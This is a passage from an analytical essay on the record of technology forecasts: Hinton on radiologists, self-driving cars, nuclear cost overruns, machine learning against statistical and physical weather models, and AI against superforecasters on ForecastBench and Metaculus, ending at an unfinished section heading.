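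An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a single outcome is weak evidence against the panel. The slow response to new results is a stronger sign of misjudgment. OpenAI had already proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis on October 6. In a comment that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a week before the full proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

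The wording of a question can also make a forecast look worse than it was. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 people, but the question required the AI to work on its own and the proof to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge worked with Claude, so his proof doesn't meet the first requirement.

Forecasters disagree widely even about how soon AI will match them at their own work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expects AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expects it to take one to two years.

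### Reading scans and replacing radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both dates have passed, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the prediction as missed.

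Demand for radiologists has grown instead. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

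His prediction was closer to the truth for that narrower task. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 29% more cancers than those who did not, and had 44% fewer scans to read. But radiologists in Vancouver spent only about 36% of their working time interpreting images, according to a 2013 study by Dhanoa and colleagues. They spent the rest on work such as performing procedures, supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, a hospital with 100 radiologists would still need 64. If faster reading led doctors to order more scans, it would need more.

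Hinton used the wrong measure. AI's accuracy on images was improving quickly and was easy to compare with a radiologist's, but the number of radiologists a hospital needs depends on all the work radiologists do. It also depends on whether regulators, insurers and courts accept a scan that no doctor has read.

### Self-driving cars

Early forecasts for self-driving cars were wrong about both the technology and its adoption. In 2016, Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. In 2019, Tesla CEO Elon Musk predicted more than a million self-driving Tesla taxis on the road by 2020. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and Tesla began a small taxi service in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

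The choice of measure was again part of the difficulty. By the mid-2010s, experimental cars could handle ordinary traffic well, but a car with no driver also has to deal with rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. An observer who counted only the share of miles the cars drove without help would have thought the work nearly finished. Suppose a car needs help once every 1,000 miles. It drives 99.9% of miles alone, but a fleet of such cars driving a million miles a day would need help 1,000 times a day. To need help only once a day, the fleet would have to be 1,000 times more reliable, yet its share of miles driven without help would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

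Self-driving cars did eventually work in some places. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, but this was still a tiny share of the country's car journeys more than five years after the Phoenix launch.

People easily overlook the delay between a working product and widespread use. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects self-driving taxis to become nearly universal eventually, but thinks city-by-city regulation will slow them down. The delay varies a great deal, though. AI software needs no new vehicles or city permits, and its sales in 2025 grew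 faster than forecasters expected.

### Forecasters with an interest in the outcome

The longest-running error in the other direction was underestimating the cost of nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond mention it as an example of the weaknesses of expert opinion, which they attribute to vested interests and to experts copying each other and relying on the same information. According to figures the US Congressional Budget Office published in 2008, 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates to build, not counting interest. The error grew for most of that period. Reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice as much as estimated, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 nearly four times as much.

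Self-interest may have biased many of the early estimates, which came from companies that wanted to sell reactors or utilities that wanted permission to build them, but it probably was not the only source of error. Utilities ordered many of the later reactors before the earlier ones were finished, so they could not yet see the full overruns. Regulators also tightened safety rules during construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and builders had to redo finished work.

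More recent estimates have also been too low. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate of about $14 billion. The utilities knew about the history of overruns but expected a new, more standardised design to prevent them.

Leaders of AI companies have a similar interest in impressive predictions, which can attract investors and staff. By September 2026 AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions, and four had missed. One of the four was Hinton's, and the other three came from people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei had predicted how much code AI would write, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the ledger picks the most prominent predictions, so its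 record can't show how often company leaders are wrong in general. An interest in the outcome also doesn't make a prediction false. Readers can give little weight to a company's predicted date and still take the test results behind it seriously, if someone else can repeat the tests.

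## What happened when machine learning challenged established forecasting methods?

Machine learning overtook established methods in both sales forecasting and weather forecasting, each time within about two years of a paper concluding that it was well behind. The size of its lead depends heavily on the measure used. In weather forecasting, machine learning models are trained on data that physical models helped to produce. There is also evidence that physical models still do better when the weather breaks records.

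### A thousand monthly series

Statistical forecasting methods usually fit a simple formula with a few adjustable numbers to the past values of a series, such as a company's monthly sales. Machine-learning methods, such as neural networks, fit far more flexible formulas. The boundary is blurred, and *On the classification of ML and statistical forecasting methods* (Januschowski, Callot and colleagues, 2019) calls it "probably of a tribal nature".

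Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, tested eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series, mostly from business and economics. The series came from M3, one of the "M competitions" that Spyros Makridakis organises to compare forecasting methods on the same data. The researchers held back the last 18 months of each series and measured how far the forecasts for those months were from the actual values. Their main measure was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error,

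sMAPE = (200/k) · Σ |Y − F| / (|Y| + |F|),

where Y is the actual value, F is the forecast and k is the number of months. A forecast of 110 for an actual value of 100 has an error of 9.5%.

For forecasts one month ahead, seven of the eight statistical methods beat every machine-learning method. The eighth, Naive 2, simply repeats the latest value with an adjustment for the season, and even it beat eight of the ten. The researchers then used the two best neural networks to forecast all 18 months. They also calculated a second measure, MASE, which divides the forecast error by the average error from repeating the value of a year earlier in the past data:

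| Method | Type | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | Statistical | 10.89% | 0.90 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | Statistical | 11.26% | 0.97 |
| ARIMA | Statistical | 11.28% | 0.89 |
| Bayesian neural network | Machine learning | 12.09% | 0.93 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | Machine learning | 12.29% | 0.96 |
| Naive 2 | Statistical | 12.77% | 1.05 |

The best network's error was 11% larger than Theta's on the first measure but only about 3% larger on the second. The network also beat simple exponential smoothing on the second measure.

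The researchers trained each network on a single series, which gave it only 63 to 108 monthly values to learn from. Several networks matched the past values more closely than the statistical methods did but predicted later ones less accurately, which suggests they had learned random noise as if it were a pattern. Makridakis and colleagues warned that longer series or other kinds of data might give different results. They also suggested that machine learning could learn how to combine the forecasts of statistical methods.

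### The M4 and M5 competitions

The next competition was already under way when their paper appeared in March 2018. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*, it ran from January 1 to May 31 of that year and included 100,000 series. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a standard statistical method with a neural network in one system, which he describes in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (2020). *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that his sMAPE was 9.4% lower than that of the main benchmark, an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing.

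The runner-up used a machine-learning algorithm to weight an average of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, much as the 2018 paper had suggested. But pure machine learning still did badly. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the benchmark, and only one beat Naive 2.

Makridakis and Petropoulos describe M4 as the start of a "forecasting spring". They contrast the winner's 19.3% improvement over Naive 2 with a 1979 study in which a sophisticated statistical method did 1.4% worse than Naive 2. But their figures for earlier studies appear to be differences in percentage points, while the 19.3% is a ratio. In M4, Naive 2 had an average error of 13.6% and the winner 11.4%, so the error of Naive 2 was 19% larger. In the M3 competition of 2000, the figures were 15.5% for Naive 2 and 13.0% for Theta, again a 19% difference.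 The two competitions used different series, so the matching ratios don't show that forecasting hadn't improved. The M4 winner's 9.4% lead over a good benchmark on the same series is better evidence of progress.

Machine learning clearly won the M5 competition, which ran from March to June 2020. Entrants forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 products at ten Walmart stores, and could use information on prices, promotions and special events. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, report that the winner was YeonJun Im, an undergraduate at a South Korean university. He averaged models built with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. His error was 22.4% lower than that of the best of 24 benchmarks, an exponential smoothing method. The other four prize-winning teams also relied on machine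 learning.

Most entrants did much worse. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat the best benchmark, and more than half lost to a naive forecast. A retailer would probably have got better forecasts from exponential smoothing than from a team picked at random.

Most of the winner's lead also came from forecasts of totals. The score gave equal weight to 12 levels of detail, from the sales of all ten stores together down to one product in one store. The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40% at the highest level but only about 3% at the three most detailed levels. Those three levels contain 42,686 of the 42,840 series, but the other 154, such as total sales by state or department, carried three quarters of the weight. A manager deciding how many units of one product to order would therefore have seen a much smaller improvement than 22.4%.

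### Better methods, more data or easier data?

Between the 2018 paper and M5, the methods changed, forecasters began to train one model on many series, and the contest moved to a different kind of data. The results of M5 alone can't show how much each change contributed.

The best evidence that machine learning methods themselves improved comes from a later test on the M3 series, where statistical methods had earlier done better. In *Statistical, machine learning and deep learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) found that combinations of newer neural networks beat most of the statistical methods, especially on monthly series and at longer horizons, although they needed far more computing time.

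Training one model on many series, which forecasters call cross-learning, gave the networks much more data. Each network in the 2018 study had at most 108 values to train on, while a model trained on all the M5 products could use up to 59 million daily sales figures. Such a model can apply Christmas sales patterns learned from thousands of products to one that has been on sale for only two months.

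Statistical methods can use cross-learning too. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) reviewed six earlier contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The winner of the first contest, in 2014, estimated seasonal and holiday patterns from whole departments of Walmart stores and then applied ordinary statistical methods.

Statistical methods won the first two of these contests, in 2014 and 2015, and machine learning won the next four, between 2015 and 2018. Bojer and Meldgaard attribute the change partly to new software and partly to the data. In the later contests, many series had days with zero sales or visits, and the data included useful information about promotions, holidays or reservations. Both features suit machine learning. They say it is impossible to know whether statistical methods would still win the first two contests today.

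This extra information also helped statistical methods. In M5, adding data on promotions and special events made one version of exponential smoothing 6% more accurate. But the best benchmark did not use these data, so some of the winner's lead over it may have come from having more information.

More recently, developers have extended cross-learning with pretrained models, which are trained once on a huge collection of series from many fields and can then forecast a new series without further training. By late 2025, models such as Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM 2.5 ranked above the standard statistical methods on GIFT-Eval, a public ranking based on 23 datasets. These models forecast numbers, unlike the language models that people use to predict world events. Public rankings may overstate their accuracy, because their training data can include the test series or closely related ones.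 Testing them on data from after their training would provide stronger evidence.

### How physical models forecast the weather

In weather forecasting, machine learning faced a much stronger established method, numerical weather prediction. This method divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move between the cells. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* notes that in the 1950s, computing a one-day forecast of a single variable on a grid with 700-kilometre spacing took 24 hours. Modern systems forecast many variables up to 15 days ahead.

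A forecast begins with millions of observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft. These don't cover the whole atmosphere, so data assimilation combines them with an earlier forecast to estimate the atmosphere's current state. A model then solves the equations for motion, mass and energy in short time steps, using approximate rules for processes smaller than a grid cell, such as the formation of individual clouds. Forecasters correct known biases in the results. They also run the model many times from slightly different starting points, and the spread of this ensemble shows how uncertain the forecast is.

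Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021), in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, asked whether neural networks could replace this process, from observations to finished forecasts. They thought it possible, but only after "a number of fundamental breakthroughs". Most attempts forecast no more than 24 hours ahead or used only a small part of the available data. Networks also had few examples of the most dangerous weather to learn from. Any one place in Germany, for instance, had fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain in a decade. Schultz and colleagues expected success to depend on building physical constraints into the networks.

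The networks of the time also used much coarser grids than physical models. *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?* (Durran, 2021) presented a network that forecast six variables on a grid with points about 1.4 degrees apart, or 155 kilometres at the equator. The main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), widely considered the best in the world, had a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres.

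### Neural networks overtake on average accuracy

In November 2022, 21 months after the paper by Schultz and colleagues, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released a description of Pangu-Weather. They had trained this network on 39 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and it made longer forecasts by feeding its own predictions back in. Google DeepMind followed with GraphCast a month later, and then with GenCast, which produces an ensemble. All three did better than ECMWF's physical models on most of the measures their developers reported:

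| Network | Published in full | Result against ECMWF's physical model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 2023 | Five-day error of 30 metres instead of 34 in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level |
| GraphCast | 2023 | More accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length |
| GenCast | 2024 | More accurate than the ensemble on 97% of 1,320 such combinations |

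The height of the 500-hectopascal level, about 5.5 kilometres up, is a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns. The percentages for GraphCast and GenCast give a tiny lead the same weight as a large one, and many of the combinations are not independent. For example, temperature forecasts at neighbouring altitudes tend to be right or wrong together.

GraphCast's training also helped it on such measures. It learned to minimise the average squared error, which favours hedged forecasts. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, a blurred forecast with some wind in both places has a smaller expected squared error than a sharp forecast of one path. GenCast avoids much of this blurring by generating many sharp forecasts.

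Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were also tested against a frozen baseline, ECMWF's forecasts for 2018. Pangu-Weather could typically forecast 10 to 15 hours further ahead than ECMWF's physical model with the same accuracy. Physical forecasts have gained roughly one day of lead time per decade, so ECMWF's might have gained about 11 hours between 2018 and late 2022. The early results therefore left some doubt about whether the networks had overtaken the version of ECMWF's model then in use.

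Daily use has largely removed that doubt. In February 2025 ECMWF began running its own neural network, the AIFS, operationally alongside its physical model, and it added an ensemble version in July. ECMWF reported that the AIFS was up to 20% more accurate on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The physical model still has a finer grid and forecasts more variables.

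It is debatable whether any of this took fundamental breakthroughs. The developers mostly adapted existing kinds of network and did not build in the physical constraints that Schultz and colleagues had expected to matter. But they solved an easier problem, because they replaced only the step that predicts how the atmosphere changes over time.

### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts are a demanding test because forecasters issue them before anyone knows the outcome, and the US National Hurricane Center publishes its errors. Early neural networks predicted storms' paths much better than their strength, partly because the training data were too coarse to show the intense winds near a storm's centre. Google DeepMind added records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones to the training data for a specialised hurricane model released in June 2025.

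In the 2025 Atlantic season, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by about 165 nautical miles (305 kilometres) on average, according to a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. The main American physical model, the GFS, was off by about 360 nautical miles. But the GFS had an unusually bad year, and a season with 13 named storms provides few independent five-day forecasts.

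The model did well again in 2026. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared it with the Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to September 6. Its track errors were as much as 30% smaller at five days, and it was about as accurate on storm strength. This is a stronger result than beating the GFS, because the official forecasters can consult many models, including this one.

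### Learning from the incumbent

Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GenCast all learned from ERA5, a record of past weather. ECMWF produced ERA5 by running its physical model over decades of observations, using the model to fill in the weather where nobody measured it. The networks also need an estimate of the current atmosphere to start each forecast, and that estimate normally comes from a physical system. If weather services stopped running physical models, most of the networks would have no estimate to start from.

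This complicates the idea that two separate technologies are competing. A better physical model can produce better training data and better starting estimates, so progress in physical modelling also helps machine learning. The system in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* comes closer to the full replacement that Schultz and colleagues had in mind, since it makes forecasts directly from observations, but its developers still used ERA5 to train it.

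Networks are also less reliable outside the range of their training data. Olivetti and Messori (2024) say in *Advances and prospects of deep learning* that researchers have studied this weakness relatively little. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested several networks, including Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physical model was more accurate, and the networks' errors grew as the weather went further beyond the old record. A physical model does not depend on past records in this way, because its equations are the same at 35 and 45 degrees.

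Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness by removing all strong tropical cyclones from a network's training data. The network then failed to predict the strongest storms, forecasting weaker ones instead. But when the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the network could still predict them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The greatest risk is therefore weather that has no precedent anywhere in the training data.

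For heavy rain, many forecasters combine machine learning with physical models. *Deep learning techniques for extreme rainfall prediction* describes neural networks that correct the output of physical models and add local detail. The networks can't fully make up for a physical model that starts from a wrong estimate of the atmosphere.

### What readers could have known in 2018 and 2021

The 2018 paper's result applied to standard networks that each learned from one short series, so a careful reader could have seen that it was narrower than the title suggested. By the time the paper appeared, machine learning had won four Kaggle contests with larger datasets, but few academic forecasters were paying attention to them.

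The same reader could not have worked out a rate of improvement from the paper, even though it reported results from three dates. In the M3 competition of 2000, the neural network's error was 8% larger than Theta's. In a contest whose results appeared in 2011, the best network's error was 2% larger, and in the new test it was 11% larger. These figures don't show that networks caught up and then fell back, because the 2011 figure is for the best of 22 specialised entries, the 2018 figure is for standard methods, and the three tests used different sets of series.

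Readers of the 2021 weather paper had better information, because researchers had begun to report results on a shared test called WeatherBench. Three results from 2020 give these five-day errors for the height of the 500-hectopascal level, compared with 34 metres for ECMWF's physical model:

| First released | Network | Error in metres |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | WeatherBench's own simple network | 77 |
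| March 2020 | Weyn, Durran and Caruana | 62 |
| August 2020 | Rasp and Thuerey | 51 |

The physical model was improving slowly, so the date when the networks would overtake it depended mainly on how fast they improved. Their error fell by 18% between March and August. At that pace, it would have reached 34 metres ten months later, in mid-2021. Pangu-Weather's error didn't fall below that level until November 2022, so the extrapolation would have been more than a year too early. Three results within six months are far too few for a reliable trend, especially as the first was meant only as a baseline for others to beat.

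Even so, this rough estimate would have been more useful than the size of the gap alone, which gave no reason to expect a crossing within a few years. Schultz and colleagues gave no date for a crossing, so their judgment can't be counted as a failed forecast, and they did expect the field to grow rapidly. But their survey of weather applications described the field as of July 2020, a month before the third result came out and seven months before their paper was published in February 2021.

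## What happened when AI was compared with expert human forecasters?

AI systems lost clearly to expert human forecasters in mid-2025 but roughly matched them in 2026, at least on questions settled within a few months. The best-known announcement that AI had caught up relied on human forecasts from 2024, and critics had good reason to doubt it. But a second contest, in which professionals make new forecasts each season, has produced nearly the same result. Neither contest has shown that AI is better or provided much evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

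### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament whose participants underestimated AI. It also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of how well AI systems predict real events. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced it with a first set of 1,000 questions. The systems now get 500 new questions every two weeks and give a probability for each. Epoch AI points out that the answers can't be in a model's training data, because nobody knows them yet.

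Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from databases of economic figures, share prices, armed conflicts and Wikipedia records. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are "market questions", taken from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. One of these asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. In the main ranking, systems are also given the market's forecast.

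The institute scores forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The institute collected its human forecasts in July 2024 and uses the superforecasters' median forecast on each question. Newer AI systems have answered only later questions, which may be easier or harder. The institute therefore adjusts each score for difficulty. For a market question, the adjusted score is

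(p − o)² − (m − o)²,

where m is the market price on the day the forecasts are due. If the market gives 80% to an event that happens and a forecaster gives 70%, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.04, or 0.05 worse than the market. For dataset questions, a statistical model splits each score into the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty. It can compare forecasters who share no questions because other AI models answered some of the same questions as each of them. The institute then adds back an average difficulty, so that the results look like ordinary Brier scores.

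### Projecting the date of parity

In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. A year earlier the median forecast of ordinary members of the public had ranked second, ahead of every AI model, but by then it had dropped to 22nd. The institute extended the trend in the best AI scores, which were improving by about 0.016 a year, and got a date close to Tyler Cowen's estimate of one to two years and far from Nate Silver's of 10 to 15. It repeated the exercise in January 2026 (95% intervals in brackets, where the institute gave them):

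| Questions | Parity date projected in October 2025 | Parity date projected in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) |
| Dataset | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | June 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | August 2026 |

The overall date is later than the other two, probably because no single model was best at both types of question.

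*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, puts the gap at 0.017. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had scored 0.117, and an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later, an improvement of 0.015. At that rate, closing the gap would take 1.13 years (0.017 ÷ 0.015), or about 14 months. The gap would close in December 2026 if counted from October 2025, when xAI ran its model, or in early 2027 if counted from January 2026, when the results came out.

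This is the crossing formula with differences instead of logarithms, because the trend is a straight line in Brier points. It also sets the incumbent's rate of improvement to zero, because the superforecasters' forecasts never change. If superforecasters had been improving by 0.005 Brier points a year, the gap would have taken 1.7 years to close.

Survey respondents gave later dates. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Many who expected an early date also thought that beating the standard wouldn't mean much because the benchmark's design favours AI.

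### The announcement of July 2026

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, one month before the projected date. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best system, from Cassi AI, had also moved ahead of the superforecasters on market questions. Judged by the benchmark, the trend line had predicted parity a few months too late, Cowen's forecast had been about right, and Silver's had been far off.

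The superforecasters still ranked first overall on July 6, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026). The claim of parity rested on p-values, each the chance of seeing a human lead at least as large as the one measured if the superforecasters and the AI system were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

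A high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equal, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. Suppose superforecasters are better by 0.010, and luck typically shifts the measured gap by 0.010 in either direction. The test will then find a significant lead only about one time in four. Otherwise, the AI system will count as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, although it is worse. A p-value of 0.14 is consistent with a true human lead nearly three times as large as the measured one, and also with a small AI lead.

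To show equality, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a gap matters and then show that the true gap is very probably smaller. The institute did not claim to have done this. It wrote that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and that they could shift as more answers came in. It also wrote that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 was becoming less reliable. It planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

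Early leads on ForecastBench have disappeared before. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list that covers only dataset questions. By April, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in their reputation. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, still makes four serious objections.

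The most basic problem with the comparison is that AI developers can enter a better system every two weeks, while the superforecasters' predictions all date from July 2024. This probably matters less than it did for weather models, because people don't get better at forecasting by a steady amount each year. But top forecasters now use AI for research, so they may well be more accurate than in 2024. A larger problem is that the human score is based on little data. By August 2026, answers were known for only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions, and those 57 make up half of their overall score.

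A baseline's score can also change when its forecasts stay the same. In March 2026 the institute switched to the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the adjusted Brier score. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. It fell because the average question difficulty, which the institute adds back when it adjusts scores, rose as new questions came in. A reader comparing the two published figures could have wrongly concluded that the superforecasters were getting worse.

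Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. On the other hand, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post thought it unfair to compare a single AI model with the median of many people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

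The third objection is that many questions are too easy or routine. Good Judgment's examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both count as market questions, but a forecaster can largely answer them from sports and climate databases. Good Judgment's clients ask about new political situations and risks with little data. About half of the market questions also have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so almost any competent forecaster will give nearly the same answer. Such questions make it harder to detect a difference between AI and human forecasters, which favors a claim of parity based on finding no difference.

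### Do the systems copy the market?

The last objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. The institute had found this itself in October 2025. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the market's figure. Cassi's system also used prices. When its forecast differed a lot from the market's, a language model reviewed the forecast and could change it. This review improved the score by nearly 0.01.

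The forum writer Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a pure copier would have scored in August 2026:

| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown, which was ten days old | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
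| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The objection is therefore right about most systems. The institute's own test models did hardly better than someone who always answers 50% when they weren't given the market price, and when they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it exactly. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market on the day forecasts were due.

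But copying can't fully explain Cassi's score, which is more than four points above that of the best possible copier. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and at least one wrote that the current price was about right. Luck could still have contributed to the two best scores. After Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, no entry beat the market by a statistically significant amount. Without that correction, the p-value was 0.004 for Cassi's lead over the market and 0.017 for the superforecasters' lead. Dominus considers the uncorrected tests fair because others had already singled out both forecasters. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it topped the same ranking, and the top entry among hundreds usually owes its position partly to luck.

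Other evidence on copying is mixed. *Beyond Brier*, a company preprint from June 2026, found that leading models added almost nothing to the market price, while superforecasters added something. It also found that its measure of added information was too noisy to rank forecasters. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the AI's forecast was below 90% for a time, the market's was in the low 90s and the superforecasters' was 100%. The superforecasters were right, but their advantage was small, because a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of only 0.006. A 100% forecast would have received the worst possible score if the cut had not come. The Federal Reserve also schedules only eight such decisions a year, so there are few to test forecasters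 on.

Betting is a more direct test, because a forecaster can't profit by agreeing with the market. The start-up FutureSearch bets when its AI's forecasts differ from market prices, and its $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi gained 6% between June and September 2026. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Neither result shows how AI forecasters do against markets in general, because the first is a modest gain over a short period and the second is among the largest returns in Kalshi's history.

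### New forecasts from professionals every season

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answers about 100 questions that AI bots answer at the same time. The professionals get three days per question and can see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts, though they might find market prices on similar events. Metaculus forms the bot team from the ten bots that did best on other questions, so a few lucky answers on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team.

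For a yes-or-no question on an event that happens, the bot team's score is

100 · ln(b / h),

where b is the probability the bots gave and h is the probability the professionals gave. Zero means the two did equally well. A score of −20 is what the bots get if they say 57% where the professionals say 70%. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give these averages:

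| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval was calculated from its p-value of 0.935. The professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025 was far too large to be luck (p = 0.00001 in Metaculus's analysis). The intervals for that season and for spring 2026 don't overlap, so the bots almost certainly caught up a great deal in between. The further change from spring to summer could easily be chance.

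A straight line through the first four seasons' scores would have predicted that the bots would keep falling behind, by another 3.5 points each quarter. In a February 2026 projection based on AI models that all used the same standard prompt, Metaculus (2026) expected AI to pass its professionals by mid-2027. The bot team, which is made up of more elaborate systems, such as one that runs several research tools in parallel, had nearly closed the gap about a year before that date.

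The delay in publishing results also misled people. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, which describes research up to May 2026, could still say that the professionals had won every season by a large margin, and Good Judgment repeated the claim in July. By then the spring season was over and the professionals' lead had almost gone, but Wilson (2026) didn't report this until September 2, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

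The professionals look stronger on other measures. In spring they beat the bot team on 64% of the questions, although the bots often won by larger margins. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. A typical bot is also much worse than the selected ten. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

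### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

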